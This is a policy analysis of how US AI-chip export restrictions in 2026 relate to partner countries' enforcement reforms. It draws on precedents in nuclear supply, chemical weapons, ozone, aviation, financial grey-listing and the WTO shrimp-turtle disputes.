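| Singapore | June 2025: on-site check; November 2026: license requirement | From February 2025: investigations and charges; November 2026: offer to facilitate US checks | Talks on "trusted access", but no removal from the list by early December |

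### The United Arab Emirates in 2007

In February 2007, BIS asked for comments on a new Country Group C for "destinations of diversion concern". Sellers would have needed licenses for more of the goods they sent there. BIS didn't name any countries, but many observers expected the group to include the UAE, because smugglers had long used Dubai to get American goods to Iran.

The proposal gave governments more information than the 2026 list does. In it, BIS set out factors it might consider, including the volume of goods passing through a country, the quality of its export controls and its willingness to cooperate with American investigators. A government could infer that an export control law would help its case. The UAE enacted such a law on August 31, 2007, six months after the proposal.

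The timing fits the idea that the UAE acted to avoid being placed in the new group, but it had other reasons too. Since 2004, the UN Security Council had required every country to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction, and in December 2006 the Council had imposed sanctions on Iran. The UAE was also becoming interested in nuclear power, for which it would want American cooperation.

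The UAE changed its law first, and enforcement came more slowly. In 2009, American critics were still complaining that the country had barely applied the law.

The UAE kept its existing access but did not gain any. BIS never created Country Group C, which is still marked "reserved" in the official table. When BIS extended its AI chip controls in 2023, the UAE was among the countries to which exports required a license. Its promotion to Country Group A:5 came 19 years after the law, and mostly for other reasons.

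### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010

In 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports.

Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The lower house of parliament approved it in April, the same month Prime Minister Najib Razak met President Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. The act covers exports, brokering, and goods passing through Malaysia to other countries. It also lets officials control unlisted goods if they have reason to suspect misuse.

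The date suggests that Malaysia wanted something to show Washington, but the government also had other reasons to act. The Khan affair had embarrassed it, and the Security Council's requirement applied to Malaysia as much as to the UAE. The 2007 proposal may have added some pressure, although it had made no progress by 2010.

Malaysia's relations with the United States improved, but it was not moved to a better country group. Its companies could buy H100s without a license until November 2026 because Malaysia had never been in the relevant D groups, not because of the act.

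### India's path to a better country group

India is the only one of these countries whose reforms clearly led to a promotion. It passed a law in 2005 that strengthened its controls on goods useful for weapons of mass destruction, and extended its export control powers again in 2010.

That November, Obama promised to support India's entry into the four multilateral export control regimes. Two months later, BIS removed India from the country groups for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile concerns. The United States thus gave India part of the reward before it had joined any of the regimes.

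India then brought its list of controlled goods closer to the regimes' lists, with a major update in 2017. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. In August 2018, BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, so more sensitive American goods could go there without a license.

The process for admitting India to the export control regimes is closer to certification than anything BIS has done with AI chips. The regimes publish their control lists, so Indian officials knew what to add to their own. The existing members, not just the United States, decided whether to admit India.

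Regime membership doesn't fully explain India's promotion. BIS promoted India even though China had blocked India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Mexico also belongs to three of the four regimes, though not the same three, yet it is not in A:5. India also had a growing defense relationship with the United States, which had named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016, largely because both governments were worried about China. That relationship was probably the reason for the promotion, with India's reforms making it easier to justify.

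The promotion also did not protect India for long. In January 2025, BIS put India in the middle tier, with the same chip allocation as countries that had done none of this.

### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

Malaysia's second reform was much faster. In March 2025, its trade minister said Washington had asked the country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. In early July, news reports said the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia announced that it would require a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country.

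The 2010 act brought Malaysia little at the time, but it gave the ministry power over unlisted goods. The ministry could therefore act within days in 2025, without asking parliament for a new law.

Malaysia had more at stake than chip access. A week before the announcement, President Trump had threatened Malaysia with a 25 percent tariff, and the two governments were still negotiating. Singapore had also charged three men in February over servers that went to Malaysia, which made it harder for Malaysian officials to ignore the problem.

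For 16 months, BIS didn't impose the restriction reporters had described. The permit rule may have helped delay it, although the administration had other reasons to wait, including its trade talks. Then BIS put Malaysia on the November 2026 list.

### What the listing did to Malaysia's incentive

A reform is worthwhile for a government only if it reduces the risk of losing access enough to outweigh the reform's drawbacks. Suppose Malaysian officials expected the permit rule to cut the risk of an American restriction from 60 percent to 20 percent. If they now think it cut the risk only to 50 percent, the rule gave them a quarter of the benefit they expected. Officials in the Philippines or Vietnam can make the same calculation before passing a rule of their own.

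BIS could reply that a permit rule doesn't by itself stop smugglers, because only honest exporters apply for permits. To catch smugglers, customs officers need to know which chips came in, so that they can notice when some are missing.

On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington had asked his predecessor to track the shipments about 21 months earlier.

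The remark suggests that BIS was right to doubt Malaysian enforcement, but it also shows that Malaysia needs help from the United States, where Nvidia keeps its sales records. License applications and sales reports under the new rule will give BIS much of the information Johari wants. If BIS shared the names in them with Malaysian customs, the listing could make the permit rule work better.

Malaysia has been more active since the Megaspeed scandal, which broke a week before BIS announced the list. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13 it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged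 re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that, after the BIS announcement, Johari said that once the ministry had the official details, it would tell all 117 approved data center projects to comply with the American rules.

When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 23, Malaysia went further and ordered those projects not to host the seven companies, lease them computing power or do any other business with them. The order in effect enforced an American blacklist, and it required no new Malaysian law.

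Malaysia's government has strong reasons to cooperate. Data centers have brought the country nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would not agree to keep out Chinese or other foreign companies that want to make chips there for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was willing to let Washington decide where American companies could send the chips they make in Malaysia. Those terms concern chip factories, not the AI chips that Malaysian data centers import, so the negotiations now seem to cover more than diversion.

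Malaysia was still negotiating on December 6. Anwar had asked two ministers to assess the damage, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was also seeking a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and had discussed the problem with Singapore's prime minister, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). A common position could give ASEAN's four listed members more leverage, or let each avoid reforms it would have made if it had negotiated alone.

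### Singapore and the Megaspeed investigations

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending an Nvidia chip from Singapore to China is not a crime there just because American rules forbid it, though lying about the chip's destination can be a crime.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, for possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that no foreign government had asked for this. But there was American pressure, as two leading members of Congress had called a few weeks earlier for tighter licensing for countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on shipments to China.

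According to the Department of Justice (2026), the US Commerce Department had already begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June.

On June 24, 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed to check what had happened to the chips and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. According to the American account, the agents worked with Singaporean law enforcement. According to Singapore's account, the check was voluntary, and Singapore first learned then of American interest in the company. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest that the two governments had investigated the same company for about four months without sharing information.

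Singaporean police questioned Huang the same day and took her passport. The case was difficult because the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. To prove that someone had lied about the destination, the police had to find out where the servers ended up, and the evidence was in other countries.

Singapore says that in July 2025, and several more times from September, it asked for American help getting information from Supermicro, the US company that supplied servers, and that it received little. In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to show that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

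The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. In the wider crackdown, Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, some of them with fraud that carries up to 20 years in prison.

Singapore changed its enforcement well before BIS listed it, using laws it already had. Its interest in protecting its reputation as a trading center could explain the change just as well as fear of losing access to chips. Singapore still became subject to the license requirement.

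### Why BIS listed Singapore when it did

The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026, after reports about the relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington on November 12 and 13, and senior officials from both governments discussed the case. Three days later, BIS announced the new list.

*Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off listing Singapore several times until his department was criticized. If that is right, officials had seen a case for listing Singapore for some time and acted when they did because of criticism in Washington, so nothing Singapore did in those last two weeks would have made much difference.

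That is discouraging for a government considering reform, but Singapore's cooperation may have been one reason Lutnick waited. If so, good enforcement bought Singapore some time, as the permit rule may have done for Malaysia.

Singapore was probably hard to leave off the list because of its trade figures. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips were used there. Revenue and chip numbers are different measures, but the gap suggests that only about one in 20 chips sold to buyers in Singapore stayed there. Most never enter the country, so even if Singapore's officials inspected every local data center perfectly, they would miss nearly all of the trade that worries BIS.

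### Singapore's offer and the agreement of November 17

On November 17, the day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies there were using AI chips. Singapore had already done this for the Megaspeed visit, so the offer mainly extended an existing practice.

Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the same day. The two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) describes an agreement to work out a deal, although its headline suggests the deal is finished. Neither government announced a quantity of chips, any conditions or a date for leaving the list.

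A week later, the prime minister said Singapore wanted to share information and find a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to Wong Pei Ting (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it.

This would let Singapore help without adopting American export controls as its own law. An inspector could examine a Singaporean company's documents as well as its servers, and so might also discover that the company had sent chips elsewhere. But the system would depend on American inspectors continuing to come. If Singapore made it a crime to break the conditions of an American license, its police could act without the inspectors. Such a law would also require Singapore to punish companies under rules it had no part in writing, and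 Singapore trades heavily with China.

On December 1, Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised Singapore's cooperation and said trustworthy buyers would keep their access. He wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). He did not say that Singapore would come off the list, which is the Commerce Department's decision.

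If the two governments published a standard for data center security and BIS used it in license decisions, companies in the region would know what to do to get chips. But BIS could approve every company that met the standard without changing its view of the country.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's response so far has been a statement by its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, that the country did not want to be a hub for sending these goods on to China and would look more closely at companies, especially data centers. The minister did not announce a new law. The promise came late, since Thailand had known from reports in July 2025 that it might face restrictions.

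Earlier in 2026, before BIS listed Indonesia, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found unused server racks missing their chips. The raid is good evidence that Indonesia was willing to help, but the empty racks are also evidence that chips had gone missing there. A country that investigates honestly can look riskier than one that never checks. If BIS counts the findings against a country that cooperates, other governments will be less eager to investigate.

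Since the listing, the Indonesian government has said it is reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment.

Little public information exists on Brazil's response, and there is no clear change in law or enforcement to judge. Brazil had made its reforms long before, passing a law on sensitive exports and joining the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995, then joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996. Neither regime covers AI chips, so membership is little evidence of whether Brazil can stop chip smugglers. But Brazil's listing shows that a country can lose easy access to chips even if it has a long-standing export control law and belongs to two of the four regimes. Brazil also has less to gain from ASEAN's common position, since it is not a member.

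### What the cases show about enforcement rules

Governments tighten their export controls when they fear losing access. The UAE acted within six months of a proposal, and Malaysia acted within days of a news report. Neither had a written promise of anything in return. The evidence that tightening controls leads to better access is weaker. Only India moved to a better group because of a long series of reforms, and the US government also wanted to strengthen India as a partner.

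These cases probably make American pressure look more effective than it is, because new laws are easier to find and record than ignored threats. Singapore has faced open pressure since early 2025 but has not made American export controls part of its own law, which shows that even a cooperative government can refuse the most obvious legal change.

Passing a law was also easier than enforcing it. The UAE took years to apply its law, and Malaysia had a permit rule for 16 months without knowing who was importing the chips. Countries will pass laws if Washington rewards them for it, but to get enforcement, Washington would have to reward results such as seized shipments, prosecutions and reliable import records, and avoid punishing countries for smuggling they uncover themselves.

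### Why none of them tests AI oversight

In each of these cases, the United States wanted to know where sensitive goods would go or who would use them. It did not ask any of these governments to test AI models, license their developers or report accidents. Nobody has offered chip access in exchange for this kind of AI oversight, so the cases can't show that such an offer would fail to improve it.

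Success in getting countries to adopt export controls would not be strong evidence that the offer would work, either. The Security Council had already required every country to have export controls, and the regimes had published lists that a government could copy, so American pressure pushed countries toward something they had largely accepted in principle. Countries have no comparable agreement on what an AI oversight law should contain.

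Export controls and AI oversight also burden different people. Stricter export controls mainly hurt smugglers and traders, although honest companies have to fill in more forms. AI oversight would burden the developers that many of these governments are trying to attract. In a country that hosts data centers but few developers, a strict AI law might impose almost no burden and change very little, because it would apply to so few companies.

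Singapore is a natural place to look for a link between AI regulation and chip access, because it has been building up its AI oversight while negotiating over chips. It signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 for technical exchanges with its AI safety institutions, and it has joined Norway and Finland in proposing ways to report AI safety incidents, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Teo, the minister responsible for this work, also met Kessler about chips. The published accounts of that meeting mention legitimate commerce, cooperation between agencies and access to American technology, but not how Singapore supervises AI.

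## Treaties and trade rules that tie supply to national regulation

No government has offered AI chips in return for AI oversight, but governments have long withheld other goods, or access to their markets, from countries whose rules they considered inadequate. They have done this with reactors, chemicals, refrigerants, airline routes, banking and shrimp. The nuclear case has the longest record and the best archives.

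### Inspections as a condition of nuclear supply

A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which engineers can extract from the used fuel and make into a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on terms for future sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

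The suppliers could already rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections, cameras and seals to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The suppliers disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry safeguards should cover. If safeguards covered only the imported reactor, the buyer could make plutonium for bombs in another one. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country.

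France refused to tie its nuclear exports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five countries give up nuclear weapons. It had not joined the treaty and considered the condition discriminatory. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, used British archives to show how much depended on that refusal. In September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favor of the condition and thought two more would follow if France agreed. The suppliers published their guidelines in 1978 without it, and the full group did not meet again until 1991.

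Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment program at the time, largely with industrial equipment that was not on the suppliers' list. As early as 1976, British officials suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which can drive enrichment centrifuges but are also used in elevators. There were no meetings at which Britain could propose a common control, so it approached manufacturers and other governments one by one. According to Stewart, coordinating controls on particular items took several years.

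In the early 1990s, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program alarmed the suppliers, and France decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1992, the group adopted the policy set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Under this policy, members should not authorize the transfer of reactors, fuel or other listed items to a country without nuclear weapons unless it has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its current and future peaceful nuclear activities. The policy did not apply to existing contracts or to supplies essential for the safety of existing reactors.

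In nuclear trade, IAEA inspectors, who don't sell reactors, check the buyer against a published model agreement, and supplier governments then decide what to sell. For chips, the United States both checks the buyer and decides what can be sold.

*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) points out that nobody inspects the suppliers. The group's guidelines are voluntary, and each government interprets them for itself. Russia shipped fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 of the group's 34 members had said this would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 2004, China used the exception for existing contracts to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement.

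Iraq also exposed a weakness in the standard itself. Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards, but in practice IAEA inspectors could monitor only the sites a government declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. By September 2026, 146 of these protocols were in force, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The suppliers require a protocol only for the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment equipment.

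It is hard to show that the 1992 condition persuaded any country to open its whole nuclear industry to inspection. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all agreed to full-scope safeguards in 1991, before the group adopted the condition. American law had required such safeguards since 1978, which probably added some pressure, but all three countries were going through large political changes. India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted full-scope safeguards, and the condition did more to restrict what they could buy than to change their policies.

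### American nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States adds its own conditions through section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which bars American companies from exporting reactors or reactor fuel to a country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. The law lists nine criteria for these agreements. The buyer must accept full-scope safeguards, physically protect the material, use none of it for military purposes, and get American consent before enriching it, reprocessing it or passing it on. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of everything supplied under the agreement.

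The State Department writes a public assessment of how the agreement meets the criteria, with a classified annex. The president must then find in writing that the agreement does not pose an unreasonable risk, and Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. To block an agreement that meets the criteria, Congress has to enact a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents in practice need two thirds of both chambers.

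This procedure has most of the parts of a certification, including a published standard, written findings and a serious consequence. However, the final decision is made by the president, who may want the sale, rather than by an independent assessor. The president can also exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria, though Congress must then vote to approve it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, every agreement now in force is classed as nonexempt, but Congress passed a separate law in 2006 excusing India from some of the requirements.

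Terms above this legal minimum can vary by country. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and to bring an Additional Protocol into force before receiving American exports. A State Department spokesperson called this "the gold standard". The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand the same of every country, and Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains no such promise on enrichment and reprocessing.

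In July 2026, the Trump administration announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, which it described as a "multi-billion-dollar" partnership (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia may also be able to enrich uranium, depending on a two-year joint study of whether this would make commercial sense. According to the AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement was expected to enter into force in December.

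The administration says a separate safeguards arrangement between the two governments can adequately replace the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) replies that the arrangement seems to cover only sites where the two countries work together, so inspectors would have no extra access to other sites. It also notes that two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified. Supporters can answer that the kingdom will be easier to influence if it has American reactors for 30 years than if it buys reactors from China or Russia.

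President Trump then said the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have normalized relations with Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. A government can meet every published nuclear requirement and still face an unrelated demand from the supplier.

Exceptions also affect countries that accepted stricter terms. The UAE's agreement entitles it to conditions no less favorable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so the UAE now has grounds to ask for a new agreement.

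### What India received without meeting the standard

By the mid-2000s, India had tested nuclear weapons, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused full-scope safeguards. It was also short of uranium for its reactors. The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt it from the group's full-scope safeguards requirement.

The group agreed on September 6, 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had offered:

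- It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.
- It would sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities.
- It would control nuclear exports in line with the group's guidelines, and would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

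In exchange, members could sell India fuel, reactors and related technology for its civilian facilities. India kept its weapons and the reactors it had designated as military. Under its separation plan, 14 of its 22 power reactors were to come under safeguards by 2014.

The decision required consensus, so every member had a veto. Austria and Ireland were still holding out when the last day of talks began, according to the Pacific Forum (2019). The main dispute was whether the text should end all cooperation automatically if India tested another bomb. The adopted text provides only that members will meet and consult if one of them thinks circumstances require it.

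Defenders of the waiver can point out that inspectors would have seen less if the group had kept insisting on full-scope safeguards, which India had refused for decades. Critics reply that India got most of the treaty's benefits without joining it, because a powerful supplier wanted India as a partner. Reitmann notes a further complaint, that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities.

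The waiver also made it harder to refuse other countries. Pakistan has asked to join the group, arguing that its credentials are as good as India's. China has blocked India's own application, saying the group should first agree on rules for all countries outside the treaty.

The commercial rewards of the deal came slowly, which shows that permission to buy a technology can be worth much less at first than either side expects. India could import fuel, but a law it passed in 2010 made equipment suppliers potentially liable for accidents, and foreign companies considered the risk too great. CSIS's *Back in Play* describes a new Indian law that largely removed that liability, 17 years after the deal. Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but did not finish the arrangements for tracking its uranium until July 2026, according to Davenport's *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium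 to India* (2026).

### Chemicals: membership as the test

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases its trade limits on whether a country has joined, not on how well it regulates its chemical industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have.

| List | Typical contents | Trade with countries outside the treaty |
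|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients with some commercial uses | Banned since 2000, in both directions |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Allowed with a certificate from the importing government |

The WTO's *International export regulations and control* attributes the ban on Schedule 1 transfers to the chemicals' high risk and few legitimate uses. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the treaty text reproduced by Acts Online requires the importing government to certify what they are for and who will use them, and to promise not to pass them on. This certificate resembles the government assurances in the January 2025 chip rule, except that the treaty specifies what it must contain.

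The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, advises members to write the treaty's export limits into their own laws, so that a company that breaks them commits an offense at home. Because members all enforce the bans, a country outside the treaty can't easily find another supplier among them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's bans on trade with non-members put pressure on the United States. In 1997, American chemical companies warned that staying out of the treaty could endanger about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it that April, five days before it took effect. There were also strong security arguments for joining, but the trade limits gave chemical companies a reason to support inspections they expected to face.

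Some 193 countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel signed but never ratified, so the treaty's limits on chemical trade with non-members failed to bring in some of the governments with the strongest security reasons for staying out.

Syria's case shows the danger of using treaty membership as the test for allowing trade. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Joining freed it from the convention's bans on trade with non-members, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

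### Ozone: an exemption for outsiders that comply

Governments wrote the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Because they worried that factories would move to countries that stayed out, they agreed to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

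The last restriction mattered to countries that made these products for export. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production but joined the treaty in 1992. Histories of the treaty often attribute that decision partly to the threat to South Korea's exports. Every country in the United Nations has now joined, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals.

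Trade restrictions were only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, its members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined in the following two years. Chemical companies had also found substitutes they could sell.

The protocol also contains an unusual exemption. If a meeting of the members finds that a nonmember fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it, members can trade with it as if it had joined. The members granted Colombia this exemption in 1992, before it joined.

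The exemption resembles certification of a national regime. The standard was public, the evidence was data on production and trade, and a decision by all the members restored access. A country that had not signed for political or procedural reasons could still earn the same treatment as a member by meeting the standard. However, the country supplied the data itself, so the finding depended on honest reporting.

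### Aviation: rating the regulator

In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It checks whether each country's aviation authority can supervise its airlines under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It does not rate the airlines themselves.

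FAA teams examine a country's aviation law, its aviation authority's staff and training, its licensing and inspections, and how the authority deals with safety problems, then put the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing flights to the United States, but they can't add routes, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared code.

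The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add routes between the two countries, while their American competitors could. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored its rating that September, after 28 months. India regained its rating in about 14 months, after hiring more inspectors. Thailand needed more than nine years, although it had set up a new aviation authority before the FAA downgraded it in December 2015.

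When Malaysia adopted its permit rule for AI chips, it had no way of knowing whether the rule would satisfy Washington. Under the FAA model, by contrast, Mexico knew which standards it had failed, and the FAA returned to check. The penalty was also mild enough for American officials to use against a close partner, because it froze expansion but let existing flights continue.

The FAA is a less neutral assessor than the IAEA, because American airlines gain when it keeps foreign competitors from expanding. But the FAA did not write the standards and does not run an airline, and ICAO audits the same aviation authorities separately, so an unfair rating would be fairly easy to notice.

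### Finance: lists that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other governments check each country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge how well its system works in practice on 11 further measures, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, which means the country has agreed to a public plan for fixing them. The FATF reviews its lists three times a year, and a team visits the country before it comes off the grey list. A much shorter blacklist contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

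The FATF leaves banks and investors to decide whether to keep doing business with a grey-listed country, and many ask more questions, charge more or leave. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They compared capital flows before and after listing, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and machine learning to select which other influences to control for.

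That effect is very large, about $32 billion for an economy the size of Malaysia's. The estimate is probably the best available, but it doesn't show what listing would cost any particular country. Governments are often listed when they have other problems that scare investors, and no statistical method can remove all of those problems' influence on the estimate. A 2016 study of international payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a more modest effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose to a record while the country was on the grey list, from March 2022 to February 2024.

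Countries respond when the FATF lists them. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others. The UAE tightened its supervision and left the list in two years. Critics object that a standard with so many parts encourages governments to pass the laws evaluators look for, whether or not money laundering falls. They also say powerful countries escape listing. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it.

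### The shrimp and turtle rulings

The United States once certified other countries' fishing rules, much as it might certify their AI rules. The case that followed is the best guide to what trade law allows.

Shrimp trawlers can catch and drown sea turtles, so the United States required its own shrimpers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape through an opening in the net. In 1989, Congress banned shrimp imports from other countries unless the State Department certified each year that they had a comparable program to protect turtles. The government first applied the ban only around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, but an American court then ordered it to apply the ban worldwide by May 1996.

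India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998, its Appellate Body, then the highest court for trade disputes, ruled against the United States. It accepted the goal, because WTO rules allow trade restrictions that help conserve exhaustible natural resources. Its objections were to the way the United States had run the program:

- Officials in effect required other countries to adopt the American program, and did not ask whether a different one protected turtles equally well.
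- They rejected shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices if the country as a whole lacked certification.
- Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, while the Asian countries had about four months.
- Washington had negotiated seriously on turtle protection with countries in the Americas, but not with the four that complained.
- Countries that failed got no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

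The United States kept the law but changed how it was applied. The State Department began accepting foreign programs that were comparably effective, even if they used other methods. It let in individual shipments of shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices, gave countries a chance to respond before a final decision, and offered technical help. It also opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean on an agreement to protect sea turtles.

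In 2001, the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's argument that the United States should have completed such an agreement before restricting trade. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to reach one were enough, since otherwise any one country could block the ban by refusing to sign.

Most of the faults in the first version were procedural. The November 2026 chip list would do badly on the same test because it also came without written reasons for each country.

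### How trade law would apply to chips

The shrimp rulings concerned imports, but the main WTO rules on goods cover exports too. Under the equal treatment rule, a country that gives an advantage to goods bound for one member must give it to the same goods bound for every other member. Letting Japan buy H100s without a license while requiring one for sales to Malaysia breaches this rule on its face.

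A second rule forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes, and it can cover licenses. In 1988, a panel under the WTO's predecessor ruled on a Japanese scheme to keep chip export prices up. The panel found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licenses for semiconductors were an illegal restriction.

The United States would therefore need an exception, and the right one depends on what it is judging.

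Conditioning chip exports on AI oversight could fall under the exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The exporting government would have to show that unsupervised AI development endangered life or health and that no milder measure would do. It would then face the same questions as in the shrimp case, including whether it accepted different but equally effective laws and treated similar countries alike. The Appellate Body also noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which linked the United States to fishing elsewhere. A similar link seems arguable for AI, since AI developed in one country can cause harm in another, but no WTO ruling has tested this.

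**Diversion to a foreign military** fits the national security exception better. A WTO member may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, which include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and an emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, the panel ruled for Russia but held that it could decide whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it.

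**Investment pledges** fit neither exception. If a government could buy better chip access by financing data centers in Ohio, the investment would not make any chips safer, and the arrangement would weaken the claim that the remaining restrictions were about security.

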